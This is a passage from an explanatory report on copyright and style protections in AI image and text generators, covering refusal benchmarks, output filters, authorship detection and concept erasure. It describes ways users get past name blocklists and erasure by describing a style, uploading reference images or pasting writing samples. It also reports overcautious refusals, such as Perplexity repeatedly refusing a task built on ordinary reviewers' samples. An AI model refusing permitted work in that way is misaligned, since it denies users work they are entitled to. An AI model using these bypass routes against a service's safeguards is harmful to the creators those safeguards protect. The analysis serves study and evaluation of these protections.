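| Video game characters | 8% | 28% |
| Comic, cartoon and manga characters | 9% | 27% |
| Celebrities | 6% | 8% |

Superheroes are easy to describe because their costumes are distinctive. One of the benchmark's descriptions of Wonder Woman wrongly gave her golden hair, but it mentioned a tiara, a lasso and a red, blue and gold costume. The description of the actor Daniel Craig listed short dark hair, blue eyes and a strong jaw, which would fit thousands of men. Developers may also have worked harder to keep real people's faces out of the training data or the results.

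Titan refused 66% of the 60-word descriptions of superheroes and villains, far more than any other model. But about half of the pictures it did return contained something recognisable, close to the average for all 14 models. The generator behind Titan's filters had evidently learned the characters too.

A service can also keep characters out of its images without refusing prompts. DALL·E 3 refused only 11% of all prompts, yet just 18% produced recognisable content. OpenAI's later GPT Image 1 refused 16%, and 40% produced recognisable content. DALL·E 3's prompt rewriting may explain the difference, although GPT Image 1 may also draw better likenesses. Hoag and colleagues could only observe the services from outside, so they could not tell these explanations apart.

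Fame made less difference to refusals than expected. The services refused the more famous subjects only 1.2 times as often as the less famous ones, but produced them 1.7 times as often. The 1.7 figure may be too high, because the vision-language model is also more likely to recognise famous subjects.

The benchmark has several other weaknesses. Its automatic judge makes a fair number of mistakes, and some of its descriptions contain strong hints. The one for Apple's logo mentions a technology company headquartered in California, which could have made both refusals and likenesses more common. Sony also owns film, music and game businesses, so it has a commercial interest in how well AI companies protect this kind of property. OpenAI has released two newer image generators since the tests. Most importantly for illustrators and novelists, the benchmark doesn't cover artistic style.

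Whether a service should refuse more descriptions is also debatable. *InGuard* (2026) proposes a safety check for image generators. In its test, prompts that name Doraemon, the Japanese robot cat, should trigger the check, but a prompt for "a round blue robot animal without ears" should not, because the test treats lookalikes as permitted. The Sony benchmark would count the resulting picture against the service if the judge recognised Doraemon. Refusing more descriptions would therefore improve a service's results on the Sony benchmark and worsen them on the *InGuard* test.

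### Describing a style

A description of a style rarely identifies one creator the way a good description of Mario identifies one character. "Loose ink and muted blues" could describe the work of the illustrator whose lighthouse the user wants, but it also fits the work of many others, and someone who types those words may never have heard of any of them.

ChatGPT offered small-town dread in place of Stephen King's style. It would have had no good reason to refuse a user who asked for small-town dread from the start. A service that redirects users to a genre has to accept requests for that genre, including from people who want King's style.

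It is harder to measure how much of a creator's style the user gets without the name. In *The Name-Free Gap*, Nagarajan and Dong (2025) tested this with a small open music model and two artists, the pop singer Billie Eilish and the pianist and composer Ludovico Einaudi. They generated clips from a general prompt, from the same prompt with the artist's name added, and from the same prompt with a few phrases, written by GPT-5, about the artist's sound. They then used two audio models to measure how close the clips were to 15 short excerpts from each artist's recordings.

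Adding the name usually brought the clips closest to the real recordings, but the descriptions had much of the same effect. On one measure for Eilish, the name made the match slightly worse, and the descriptions produced the closest match. Descriptions written for one artist did less to bring the clips closer to the other artist's recordings, and sometimes moved them further away.

The result for Einaudi is weaker than it looks, because all five descriptions mentioned a piano and the general prompt did not. Almost any piano music would probably have come closer to his recordings than unspecified instrumental music, and a comparison with a pop singer cannot rule this out. Comparing the clips with recordings by other pianists would show whether the descriptions captured Einaudi's style or only his genre. The study also used no human listeners, and they might not have recognised either artist.

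In *Erasing with Precision*, Fuchi and Takagi (2025) applied 11 concept-erasure methods to Stable Diffusion 1.4, an early open-weight image model, to remove the styles of Van Gogh, Monet, Hokusai and Greg Rutkowski. They then tried prompts that suggested each artist without naming them. After one method had supposedly erased Van Gogh's style, a request for a painting of a starry night still produced a picture that looked like his work.

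Each method received a score from 0 to 1 on these prompts, with higher scores for better erasure. Scores ranged from 0.43 to 0.69 for a group of characters and logos that included Pikachu and Iron Man. For the four styles, they ranged from 0.18 to 0.58, but the method with the highest score had badly damaged the model's other pictures. The next best scored 0.42. On a separate test with the artist's name in the prompt, every method scored above 0.9. The methods had mostly stopped the artist's name from producing the style, but other words could still produce it.

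Fuchi and Takagi chose prompts that had brought out the style in the original model, so the scores do not measure how often an ordinary description would do so. The starry night example also describes only a subject, not brushwork or colour. As with the plumber, someone who just wants a night sky could get Van Gogh's swirls without asking for them.

A service could ask a language model which creators a description suggests, and refuse when one clearly stands out. This is close to what He and colleagues did for characters, but with styles it would protect famous creators more than others, as blocklists do. The model would probably match small-town horror with Stephen King and a gentle hand-painted countryside with Studio Ghibli, so the service would refuse many people who only wanted the genre. The model would be unlikely to recognise a little-known illustrator even from an exact description.

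Longer descriptions give the service more evidence of which creator the user means. In the Sony tests, Titan refused 42% of the 60-word descriptions but only 29% of those with about 30 words. A prompt that combines an illustrator's usual subjects, colours, tools and compositions is less likely to match the illustrator's work by coincidence than one that asks only for muted blues. But the service would still have to decide how many shared traits are too many, and courts have not settled that question.

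### Reference images and pasted samples

Users can also show a service what they want, since many image models accept a picture along with the text. *PaintBench* (2026), a test of how precisely models edit pictures, covers three proprietary and eight open-weight models. In the Ghibli trend, users uploaded family snapshots to be redrawn. A user could instead upload one of the illustrator's harbour scenes and ask for a lighthouse in the same style. The prompt would not name or describe the illustrator, and the user might not know who made the picture.

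An image model can imitate a creator by name only if its training data linked that name with enough of their pictures. An uploaded reference image supplies the style directly, so users can also imitate illustrators who are too obscure to imitate by name.

A service could compare each upload with a database of known artworks, or use a vision-language model to guess the artist, but neither method would show who uploaded the picture. Illustrators have good reasons to use their own work as a reference, for instance to draft a background that matches the rest of a book, and an accurate check would block those uploads too.

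A ban on uploaded artwork would stop people from restoring a damaged family portrait or recolouring a child's drawing. Asking users to confirm that they have the right to use a picture would avoid this, but it relies on their honesty. The ban would be simpler to enforce, as long as software could tell artwork from other pictures.

A user can request an imitation of a writer without naming them by pasting in a few pages and asking for more in the same voice. In *Catch Me If You Can?*, Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025) tested six language models on 400 ordinary writers, giving the models five samples of each writer's work and a summary of what the new text should say. Software trained to judge whether two texts have the same author accepted about 95–97% of the imitated news articles and emails as the writer's own, 50–66% of the forum posts, and only 17–21% of the blogs. Using ten samples instead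 of two made little difference.

The figure for news is misleading because the software also accepted 93–94% of the articles that models wrote without any samples. It probably responded more to topic and format than to the writer's voice. Blogs are a better test because personal style varies more in them. The software accepted 8–10% of the blog posts written without samples, and providing samples roughly doubled that rate.

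Gupta and Ishihara (2026), in *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, tested newer models on a harder task. They chose 100 Amazon reviewers with unusually consistent styles and gave six models three reviews by each person. They then asked the models to review a different kind of product in the same style. Google's Gemini 3 Pro came close enough to pass as the same author 32.5% of the time. The other five, which included versions of GPT 5.2 and Claude Opus, did so between 0% and 2.5% of the time.

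Much of Gemini's success came from copying. Its reviews contained around 700 exact matches with sentences in the samples under each of two sets of instructions, one of which told it not to copy. Gupta and Ishihara found only 58 exact matches when they compared the reviewers' own reviews with each other.

A service can catch copying like this much more easily than imitation of a voice. It already has the pasted text, so it can remove any matching sentences from the new text without knowing who the author is. Text that imitated the reviewer's habits without repeating any sentences would pass that check.

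Novelists may be easier to imitate than Amazon reviewers, because language models have often trained on their books or on writing about them. If a model connects a pasted page with the author's other work, the page could partly serve the same purpose as a name. Neither study tested this, and newer models may also be better at imitating unknown writers.

Some services already refuse pasted samples. Gupta and Ishihara had to leave Perplexity out of their comparison because it repeatedly refused the task, even though the samples came from ordinary reviewers. A rule against all pasted samples also affects people who paste in their own emails to get a draft that sounds like them, the use Wang and colleagues had in mind.

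## Measuring resemblance and filtering the output

A service can also use an output filter, which checks what the model made instead of what the user requested. The filter works whether the user typed a name, described a style or uploaded a sample. It can also catch a resemblance the user didn't ask for, such as Mario appearing in an image for a plumbing firm. But the service has to generate the content first and sometimes throw it away, and it needs software that can measure how closely the result resembles somebody's work.

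Software that filters a model's output can check it for copies of stored works, recognise known characters and faces, or score how closely it resembles a creator's style.

### Matching against stored works

For text, the simplest filter keeps a copy of each protected work and searches the model's output for long runs of the same words. A looser version counts the short phrases that two passages share. In their study of Amazon reviewers, Gupta and Ishihara broke sentences into overlapping groups of three words. They compared two sentences using Jaccard similarity, which is the number of groups they share divided by the number of distinct groups across both. One reviewer had written, "Convincing fitbit to implement it is the hard part", and a model wrote, "Convincing the developers to implement it is the hard part". These sentences share five of their ten distinct groups, so they score 0.5.

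This measure was good at detecting copying. Gupta and Ishihara took the highest score for each reviewer and averaged the results. Comparing each reviewer's own reviews with one another gave an average of 0.33, because people reuse their favourite phrases. Gemini's imitations averaged more than 0.9, and those of the other five models stayed below 0.3. A cut-off roughly midway between 0.33 and 0.9 would have caught most of Gemini's copying without flagging reviewers for normal reuse of their own phrases.

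A filter that looks for matching phrases misses paraphrase. If a model retells a chapter and changes a few words in every sentence, most of the matches disappear, even though the characters and the order of events stay the same. The filter also misses style, because two stories can both have long, winding sentences and dry asides without sharing a phrase.

Exact matching is even less useful for pictures, because changing one pixel defeats it. Developers instead train a copy detector to turn a picture and its cropped or recoloured versions into similar lists of numbers. *Measuring Style Similarity in Diffusion Models* (Somepalli, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) used such a detector to find near-duplicates in a collection of web images, with a similarity cut-off of 0.8. A filter could compare each new picture with a library of an illustrator's paintings in the same way. It would catch a reproduction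 of a lighthouse painting in the library, but not a new lighthouse in the same style.

The score usually comes from cosine similarity, which measures how far two lists of numbers point in the same direction:

cos(A, B) = (A₁B₁ + A₂B₂ + … + AₙBₙ) / (|A| × |B|)

Here |A| is the length of list A, meaning the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. If each picture had only two numbers, (3, 4) and (4, 3) would score (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) would score 0. Identical lists score 1. Real systems use hundreds of numbers per picture or text, and few of them correspond to anything a person could name. Some researchers instead report cosine distance, which is 1 minus the similarity.

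Someone then has to choose the threshold, the score at which the service blocks the result. A lower threshold catches more imitations but also blocks more work that isn't an imitation. Researchers often pick the score that best separates matching and non-matching pairs in a set where they already know the right answers. This method usually treats a missed imitation and a wrongly blocked picture as equally bad, which a service, an illustrator and a user would each have reason to dispute.

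### Recognising characters, faces and logos

The service asks a vision-language model whether the output contains a known character, celebrity or logo. The model has learned what Mario looks like from many pictures, so it can recognise him even in a pose nobody has drawn before. A library of stored pictures is little help in that case.

Sony AI needed a detector like this to judge the results of its benchmark, so Hoag and colleagues tested 14 open-weight vision-language models on 14,809 images. They made 8,881 of the images with Stable Diffusion 3 Medium and collected the rest from the web. People checked each image for a specific character, celebrity or logo and found it in 6,885 of them. The models received neither the name of the character, celebrity or logo nor the original prompt.

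The best model, a version of Alibaba's Qwen3-VL, classified 67.7% of the images correctly and had an F1 score of 71.3%. F1 combines recall, the share of true cases that the detector flags, with precision, the share of its flags that are correct. These two results and the image counts imply that the model flagged about 5,940 of the 6,885 true cases and about 3,840 of the 7,924 other images. That is a recall of about 86%, a precision of about 61% and a false-alarm rate of about 48%.

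An F1 score of 71.3% is not much better than the roughly 63% a detector would have scored by flagging every image in this test. When Qwen3-VL correctly flagged an image with a single subject, it usually gave the right name. It was worse at recognizing when there was nothing to flag. Hoag and colleagues note that an earlier test of seven older models found the same pattern, with recall above 80% and precision below 60%.

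### When most pictures are innocent

Nearly half of the images in Sony's test were true cases, but the share on a general-purpose image service is probably much lower. Suppose a service makes 10,000 pictures and 1% of them, or 100, contain a protected character. A filter as accurate as Qwen3-VL would catch about 86 of these. It would also block about 48% of the other 9,900 pictures, or roughly 4,800, which is more than 50 mistaken blocks for every correct one.

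The test probably overstates this problem for ordinary traffic, because its innocent images were unusually hard to classify. Hoag and colleagues got them from prompts that named a character, celebrity or logo, or from web searches for one, so a typical innocent image was a failed attempt at Wonder Woman or a stray search result.

Human labellers also checked each image only for the subject of the prompt or search, whereas the models had to report any character, celebrity or logo they detected. If a search for Luigi returned a picture of Mario, the test would have counted a model's correct identification of Mario as a false alarm.

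It is unknown how much better the detector would do on ordinary pictures, but it would have to do far better to work as an automatic block. The table shows what would happen to the same 10,000 pictures at lower false-alarm rates, assuming the filter still caught 86 of the 100 true cases.

| False-alarm rate | Innocent pictures blocked | Share of blocks that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 48% (implied by Sony's test) | About 4,800 | 2% |
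| 5% | 495 | 15% |
| 1% | 99 | 46% |
| 0.1% | About 10 | 90% |

A service has some advantages over the models in the test. It has the prompt, which would often help the detector identify a vague figure in a red cap as Mario or rule him out. It could also use a stronger proprietary model, and it could respond to a flag by generating a new picture that is less like the suspected character instead of refusing.

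A detector can't tell whether the user has permission, however. Nintendo's own designers would set off a perfect Mario detector every time.

### Scoring an artist's style

Style is harder to check because there is no single thing to find. Researchers commonly measure style in pictures using Contrastive Style Descriptors (CSD), which Somepalli and colleagues developed.

The researchers searched the captions of 12 million web images for the names of artists, art movements and media to use as tags. After removing duplicates, they had 511,921 images with 3,840 tags. They then trained an existing image model to produce similar lists of numbers for pictures that shared a tag and different lists for pictures that did not. The model also learned to produce much the same list for a picture after it was flipped, rotated or resized. Developers often train image models to ignore changes in colour and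 sharpness too, but the researchers did not, because colour and sharpness are part of an artist's style.

To score a new picture, the software averages the lists for an artist's real paintings and measures the cosine similarity between that average and the new picture's list. Somepalli and colleagues looked at pictures that Stable Diffusion 2.1 made in the styles of 96 artists. They suggested that a score below 0.5 means the style is absent and a score above 0.8 strongly indicates that it is present. Greg Rutkowski's score was low, which fits reports that using his name in a prompt no longer produced his style in version 2.

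CSD is good at searching. In a collection of about 80,000 works by 1,119 artists, the closest match CSD found for a painting was by the same artist about 65% of the time, whereas a random guess would be right less than 0.1% of the time. That makes it very useful to an illustrator looking for possible imitations, who can ignore the bad matches, but a filter that blocked pictures automatically would act on the bad matches too.

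The suggested cut-offs don't transfer well between artists either. In *When Style Similarity Scores Fail*, Frochte (2026) measured how closely each of 1,799 public-domain works by 91 artists matched the rest of the same artist's work. The typical score was 0.81 for the Japanese printmaker Tōshūsai Sharaku but only 0.25 for the Russian painter Mikhail Vrubel, whose works vary far more. A cut-off that suited Sharaku would treat most of Vrubel's own paintings as someone else's work. A service could set a separate cut-off for each artist, but only if it had enough of that artist's work.

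Frochte also tested how well CSD could tell whether two works were by the same artist. At the threshold where the two error rates were equal, it missed about 20% of same-artist pairs and wrongly matched about 20% of different-artist pairs. A classifier trained on other artists' work cut both rates to about 16%.

Those error rates are for a single comparison, but a filter that protects 1,000 artists has to compare every picture with all of them. Even if the chance of a false match with any one artist were 1 in 10,000, and the comparisons were independent, nearly 10% of pictures that imitate no one would match somebody. To keep false matches from rising as the list of protected artists grows, the filter has to require a closer resemblance to each artist, so it will miss more real imitations.

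A filter's decision could depend on which image model the company uses to measure style. *Back to Back with a Copy* (2026), a study of AI imitations of contemporary art, compares pictures using five models because each captures a different aspect of style. It lists texture and colour for one model and the meaning of the picture for another.

A vision-language model can also score style. *Salvation Lies Within* (2026) includes a prompt that tells such a model to compare the brushstrokes, texture, colour and shapes in two pictures, ignore their subjects, and give a score from 0 to 10. A single score is easier for an outsider to understand than a list of 768 numbers. But Fu and Conde (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Misinformation in Art*, tested vision-language models on nearly 40,000 paintings by 128 artists and found that the models had limited ability to identify the painter. Newer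 models may be better.

### Artists who paint alike

Better software won't remove every error, because some artists' work really does look alike. Frochte compared the typical similarity between two works by the same artist with the typical similarity between that artist's works and those of the closest other artist. For 23 of the 91 artists, the other artist was closer. These are four of them:

| Artist | Similarity to own works | Closest other artist | Similarity to that artist |
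|---|---|---|---|
| Eugène Delacroix | 0.372 | Francisco Goya | 0.455 |
| Raphael | 0.335 | Andrea Mantegna | 0.420 |
| Kawanabe Kyōsai | 0.479 | Tōshūsai Sharaku | 0.527 |
| Isaac Levitan | 0.289 | Ivan Shishkin | 0.319 |

Frochte had only about 20 works per artist, so most of the individual results are uncertain. When Frochte repeatedly resampled the works, only Delacroix and Kyōsai stayed clearly on the wrong side. The total was more stable, ranging from 16 to 28 artists. Three other image models had similar trouble with artists from the same tradition.

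Part of the problem is that CSD scores are too high in crowded regions, where many works have similar numbers. Goya's works sit so close together that several other artists appear to resemble him. Frochte corrected for this by lowering a score when the works involved were also close to many others. When Frochte compared each work with an artist's whole collection, as a filter might, the correction reduced the number of artists whose work was closer to another artist's than to their own from 15 to 4.

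The correction was less reliable for AI imitations. Frochte fine-tuned the image model FLUX on Kyōsai's work and checked whether its pictures scored closer to Kyōsai or to Sharaku. The correction raised the number that scored closer to Kyōsai from 7 to 47 out of 60. But for imitations of Levitan, it raised the number that scored closer to him only from 5 to 6 out of 60, and the rest scored closer to Shishkin. If Levitan were alive and on a list of protected artists, a filter that blocked only pictures whose best match was on the list could miss nearly all of these imitations.

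A high score therefore doesn't prove that a model imitated the artist. Levitan and Shishkin both painted realistic Russian landscapes, and a user who asked for a Russian forest in oils might get something close to both. Two illustrators may have had the same teacher, or admired the same older artist whose work anyone may now copy. The score measures how similar two pictures are by the software's criteria. People who think only imitation is wrong will also want to know where the likeness came from, which the score can't show.

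### Identifying a writer's style

Forensic linguists have long used software to work out who wrote a disputed text. Authorship attribution picks the most likely writer from a list of candidates. A filter that protects a list of novelists would need this method, with an option to answer "none of these". Authorship verification estimates whether the same person wrote two texts, which a filter would need to do when comparing a new story with the pages a user pasted in.

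Before testing AI imitations, Wang and colleagues tested their software on human writing. Verification was right about 88–91% of the time. Attribution placed the real writer among its top five guesses about 80–96% of the time, from lists of 50 to 150 candidates. Despite this accuracy, a filter that blocked a story whenever a protected novelist appeared among the five guesses would block many stories.

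Attribution, like verification, partly relied on subject matter. When language models were given no samples of a writer's work, attribution ranked the intended journalist in the top five for 84–88% of the news articles, probably because the journalists covered different subjects. For blogs, the figure was only 16–20%, rising to 38–44% when the models were given five samples. A filter built this way could flag text that shares a novelist's usual subjects but not their voice.

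To choose a threshold, Gupta and Ishihara collected 2,144 pairs of Amazon reviews by the same person and 2,144 pairs by different people. A cosine distance of about 0.265 best separated the two groups. Same-author pairs had an average distance of 0.197 and different-author pairs 0.371, though the groups overlapped. The best threshold ranged from 0.12 to 0.40 across the six authorship models they tried, so a law that set one number for every service would make little sense.

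Most of the AI imitations were far from the threshold. Gemini's reviews had an average distance of 0.300 from the reviewer's real ones, and Claude's 0.377. The other four models averaged more than 0.4, which is further than a typical review by a stranger. A filter with this threshold would have let through most of Gemini's imitations and nearly all of the others.

This could mean the imitations were poor and did not need blocking. But the software may also have been responding to habits of the AI models that readers would overlook. Contractions and common words such as "Compared" helped a separate classifier distinguish the models from each other and from people. An imitation could have King's pacing and sense of dread and still score far from his books because of how the model uses apostrophes. Gupta and Ishihara warn that text that fails an authorship test may still fool ordinary readers.

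Neither study used human readers to judge the imitations. Researchers could find out which imitations readers recognise by asking people who know an author's books to judge a few hundred AI stories. They could then choose the measure and threshold that best match the readers' answers.

Five of the six models that Gupta and Ishihara tested produced closer imitations of reviewers whose writing was more consistent. An unusual style made no clear difference. A novelist who writes each book in a different narrator's voice would be harder to imitate by this measure, and also harder for a filter to protect.

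### Judging plot, character and voice

Phrase matching is too narrow to catch a retold story, and authorship software isn't designed to compare plots or characters. In *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models*, Scharrenberg and Sun (2026) propose PSALM, a framework that uses a language model to compare two texts more as a lawyer might. They based it on EU copyright law, which they read as protecting an author's expressive choices even without verbatim copying.

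PSALM has ten evaluators. Six measure similarity in writing style, narrative voice, characters, plot, scenes and the fictional world. The other four check for parody, pastiche, quotation and stock elements of the genre, any of which might make a resemblance lawful. For each evaluator, a judge model compares the texts on five or six points, weighs the answers, and assigns one of five scores from 0 to 1. Scharrenberg and Sun chose the weights themselves. For writing style, vocabulary and sentence structure count the most and tone the least.

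The test of PSALM used Llama 3.2 1B, a very small open-weight model, and passages by 11 Dutch authors from before 1900, translated into modern Dutch and English. Before fine-tuning, the model's average scores for writing style and narrative voice ranged from 0.08 to 0.30. After fine-tuning on about 500 passages, they rose to between 0.97 and 1. But the scores for matching words rose just as high, which means the model was mostly reproducing the passages. A copied passage has the same style as the original, so this part of the experiment doesn't show that PSALM can detect style when the wording is different.

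Scharrenberg and Sun used unlearning, further training intended to make a model forget chosen material, on about 130 of the passages. The model stopped reproducing these passages exactly, and its scores for partly matching words fell to about 0.15–0.20. Its scores for style and voice fell to about 0.25–0.35, close to PSALM's "somewhat different" level. Some outputs still counted as very similar in their characters or fictional world, and a filter for exact copies would have passed them.

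Some of that remaining similarity may have come from the prompts. The original model received only general themes, while the fine-tuned and unlearned models received detailed prompts that mentioned characters, settings or events from the passages. A model that had never seen the books might have produced some of the same resemblances from those detailed prompts.

The evidence that PSALM's scores are accurate is also limited. The researchers wrote 50 pairs of texts, each meant to earn a particular score, and ran every pair five times. All ten evaluators came within 0.1 of the intended score at least 92% of the time, with the largest errors coming from the evaluators for characters and pastiche. This shows that the judge model applies the instructions consistently, but no copyright lawyers checked whether they agreed with the scores.

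Pastiche also poses a problem in principle for filters, because EU law has an exception for it. PSALM treats pastiche as a skilful and respectful imitation of another artist's style, so a new story that closely follows a novelist's style would score highly for similarity and could also score highly for a possible defence. Scharrenberg and Sun leave the final decision to people, but a filter has to either block the story or let it through.

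PSALM would be slow to run on every chatbot answer. It needs a particular passage to compare the answer with, and the six similarity evaluators alone require 42 steps for each pair of texts. But an auditor could run it on a few hundred outputs, or a service could save it for cases where a faster check had already found a likely source.

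## Removing a creator's style from the model

A service that relies on blocklists and filters still runs a model that can imitate the illustrator. A developer could instead try to remove that ability by leaving the illustrator's work out of the training data, or by using concept erasure, which alters a trained model so that the style stops appearing. Unlike a filter, changes to the weights stay in the model when somebody downloads it.

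### Leaving a creator out of the training data

A developer could delete a creator's pictures from the training data, which removes most of what the model could learn the style from. Alternatively, the developer could keep the pictures and delete the creator's name from their captions. Prompting with the name would then no longer produce the style, but the model would still learn it, and a user might get it by describing it.

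Too few training pictures can keep a model from learning a subject. In *Invasive Diffusion*, Baio (2022) describes asking Stable Diffusion for "portrait of andy baio" and getting pictures that didn't look like him, although photographs of him were online. The model's pictures of Danny DeVito and the cartoon cat Garfield got little more than the general shape and colouring right.

Stability AI filtered sexual content, not artists' work, out of the training data for Stable Diffusion 2, although people sometimes cite the model as an example of removing artists. The filter also discarded many harmless pictures of people, and the company loosened it for version 2.1 a few weeks later. Greg Rutkowski's name probably lost its effect in prompts because version 2 used a new text encoder, not because his pictures had been removed. OpenAI had trained the version 1 encoder on a private collection of captioned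 pictures, while the version 2 encoder was trained on public data and probably linked his name less strongly to his work.

Stable Diffusion 2 is therefore poor evidence about the effects of excluding an artist's work from training. It does show that an artist's name can stop working in prompts while their pictures remain in the training data, so a company could easily claim to have removed an artist when it had not.

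Removing an artist's pictures from the training data properly would be harder, because other people repost them without credit, shorten or misspell the artist's name, and paint in the same manner. The developer might not need to find every copy, since Verma and colleagues found that imitation improved sharply only at around 100 to 200 pictures, but their estimate is rough. A creator who objects after a model's release has to wait for the next model, because removing pictures properly means training again from the start. Sun, Zhong and colleagues (2026) write in *ActErase* that retraining is expensive and unpredictable, and can make the model worse at other things.

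### Training a finished model to avoid a style

Concept erasure avoids that cost by changing an existing model. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues published an early method, Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), in 2023, and researchers still compare newer methods with it.

ESD relies on the way image models remove noise. At each step, the model predicts which part of the current image is noise, and its prediction depends on the prompt. Comparing the prediction for "Van Gogh" with the prediction for an empty prompt shows which way the name pushes the picture. ESD trains the model to go the other way:

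1. The developer makes two copies of the model, freezes one and trains the other.
2. The copy in training starts generating a picture for the prompt "Van Gogh" and stops partway, leaving a noisy image x.
3. The frozen copy predicts the noise in x twice, once with the prompt "Van Gogh" and once with an empty prompt.
4. The developer uses these predictions to calculate a target on the opposite side of the empty-prompt prediction.
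5. Training adjusts the other copy so that its prediction for "Van Gogh" moves closer to the target. The process then repeats, typically about a thousand times.

In symbols, with ε₀ for the frozen copy's prediction and ε for the prediction of the copy in training:

target = ε₀(x) − η × [ε₀(x, "Van Gogh") − ε₀(x)]

loss = ‖ε(x, "Van Gogh") − target‖²

Training reduces the loss, which is a squared distance, and η sets the strength of the erasure. Suppose that, for one value in the image, the frozen copy predicts 0.2 with an empty prompt and 0.5 with the name. The name raises the prediction by 0.3, so if η is 1, the target is 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1. After training, the name should lower the prediction by 0.3 instead.

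ESD needs only a name the model already responds to, not any of the artist's pictures. But its loss has no term to preserve the styles of other artists, which depend on many of the same weights.

Many later methods add that protection and give the model something definite to produce instead. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SELECT*, express the general aim as finding the change in weights that minimises this sum:

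D(new model on the target, old model on the anchor) + λ × D(new model on other concepts, old model on other concepts)

D measures the difference in behaviour, and λ sets how much weight the other concepts get. The anchor is the concept the developer wants in place of the target, such as plain "art" instead of "Van Gogh".

The choice of anchor strongly affects the result. *SELECT* tested five kinds of anchor on ten targets, including a corgi, Pikachu and the Eiffel Tower. Anchors that resembled the target left too much of it in place, and unrelated anchors did the most damage to other concepts. The best compromise was a clearly different member of the same category, such as another breed of dog for the corgi. For an illustrator, the equivalent could be another illustrator's style, and the model would then imitate that illustrator instead.

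Erasing a concept takes less computing time than retraining the model. In *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Shi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2026) measured how long different methods took to prepare a model to erase ten concepts on one graphics processor (GPU). ESD took 540 seconds. Unified Concept Editing (UCE), which calculates new weights directly instead of training them, took almost no time.

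### Editing while the picture forms

A company that runs its own model can also leave the weights unchanged and alter the activations, the numbers the model computes while it generates a picture.

In *SHIFT*, Konovalova, Idrisov and Alanov (2026) remove a style by editing the model's activations. They write 20 pairs of prompts that are identical except that one prompt in each pair adds a phrase such as "Van Gogh style". They record the activations for both prompts and average the differences across the pairs to get a direction that represents the style. When a later prompt asks for Van Gogh's style, the software subtracts some of that direction from the activations.

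The amount it subtracts depends partly on how closely the prompt matches the artist's name, as measured by a text encoder. The encoder represents artists' styles with similar numbers, so many unrelated prompts match any given artist slightly. Konovalova and colleagues switch off the main edit when the match is below a set threshold, to avoid altering all of those pictures. A prompt that describes the style without naming the artist could also fall below the threshold and avoid most of the edit.

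SHIFT works on FLUX.1, a much larger model than those in most erasure research, and takes about eight minutes to prepare for each style. One GPU could prepare it for 1,000 artists in under six days. Konovalova and colleagues recommend it for hosted services, because the model still contains the style and anyone with the weights could run it without the edit.

ActErase replaces activations instead of subtracting from them. Sun and colleagues run the model on two prompts, one with the unwanted concept and one unrelated to it, and find the activations that respond more strongly to the first. During later requests, the software overwrites those activations with values from the unrelated prompt.

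### Is the style really gone?

Sun and colleagues tested ActErase with 50 prompts for each of three artists and used a classifier to match the resulting images to artists. Before erasure, the classifier ranked Van Gogh first for 80% of the Van Gogh images and in its top five for 96%. ActErase cut these figures to 0% and 10%. The results for Leonardo da Vinci are much less informative, because the classifier never ranked him first even before erasure.

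Shi and colleagues used GPT-5 as the judge and got much less encouraging results. Their own method, NLCE, edits the model without retraining it and is designed to preserve similar concepts. GPT-5 still detected Van Gogh's style in 55% of the pictures after NLCE was used to remove it, and in 75–100% after nine other methods.

Several methods appear in both papers, and the results for Van Gogh barely resemble each other:

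| Method | Classifier ranked Van Gogh first (Sun and colleagues) | GPT-5 recognised Van Gogh (Shi and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 80% | 95% |
| ESD | 36% | 75% or 100%, depending on the version |
| UCE | 2% | 95% |
| AdaVD | 2% | 76% |
| ActErase | 0% | Not tested |
| NLCE | Not tested | 55% |

One paper found that UCE almost always worked, while another found that it almost always failed. Both groups used early versions of Stable Diffusion, so the model probably doesn't explain much of the gap. They may have used different settings, and GPT-5 may detect traces of a style that the classifier misses. In the first test, AdaVD's 2% result came with severe damage to the model's ordinary pictures.

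GPT-5's verdicts also have problems. Shi and colleagues tried to remove the style of Kelly McKernan, a living American artist who is suing Stability AI. GPT-5 recognised McKernan's style in 80% of the pictures before erasure and in 100% after one version of ESD, a rise that is hard to explain if the score measures only what ESD removed. NLCE lowered the recognition rate to 55%, and one older method lowered it to 50%.

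Neither group asked people to identify the artist. Until someone does, a company could truthfully report that it had removed Van Gogh's style by one measure, even if the style remained obvious by another.

Erasing faces works much better. NLCE cut recognition of three celebrities, including Elon Musk and Bill Clinton, to between 0% and 1.3%.

Most tests of style erasure use prompts that contain the artist's name, which is the easiest case. In Fuchi and Takagi's starry night example, Van Gogh's style still appeared after erasure when the prompt left out his name, so success on prompts with names may not carry over to prompts that use descriptions instead. Researchers have also recovered erased styles and other concepts from models.

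### Why a style is harder to remove than a face

Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026) argue in *From Concept Erasure to Style Purification* that researchers have been treating style too much like an object. The three also worked on *SELECT*, which used more than 70 artist styles, 70 objects and 70 celebrities to measure which parts of Stable Diffusion 1.4 were responsible for successful erasure.

They looked at 16 cross-attention layers, the parts of the model that connect the words of the prompt with the picture. For each target, they took the original model and replaced one layer with the same layer from a version that had undergone erasure. They then measured how much less strongly the target appeared in the pictures. After repeating this for all 16 layers, they divided each layer's effect by the total, which gave it a share p. Their measure of dispersion is:

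N = 1 / (16 × sum of p²)

N is 1 if every layer has an equal share and 1/16, or about 0.06, if one layer has the entire share. Multiplying N by 16 gives the number of equally important layers that would produce the same score.

| | Artist styles | Objects | Celebrities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dispersion (N) | 0.702 | 0.635 | 0.229 |
| Equivalent number of equal layers | 11.2 | 10.2 | 3.7 |
| Share of the most important layer | 21% | 26% | 72% |
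| Share of the top five layers | 66% | 70% | 89% |

Editing only the most important layer would produce most of the effect for a typical celebrity but only about a fifth of it for a typical artist. This fits the much better results for faces in the NLCE tests.

Artist styles and objects are fairly close, though, and the big gap is between them and celebrities. Part of that gap could come from the measurements. Zhang and colleagues used face recognition for celebrities, but for styles and objects they used CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a piece of text. A face recogniser might stop identifying someone after one important change, while a CLIP score might fall gradually. The comparison between styles and objects avoids this problem because it uses CLIP for both.

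### Damage to everything else

Removing one style can also change pictures that have nothing to do with it. To see which other concepts are affected, Zhang and colleagues chose 24 for each target: eight closely related to it, eight moderately related and eight distant. They generated pictures of each concept before and after erasing the target and measured how much the content and style had changed.

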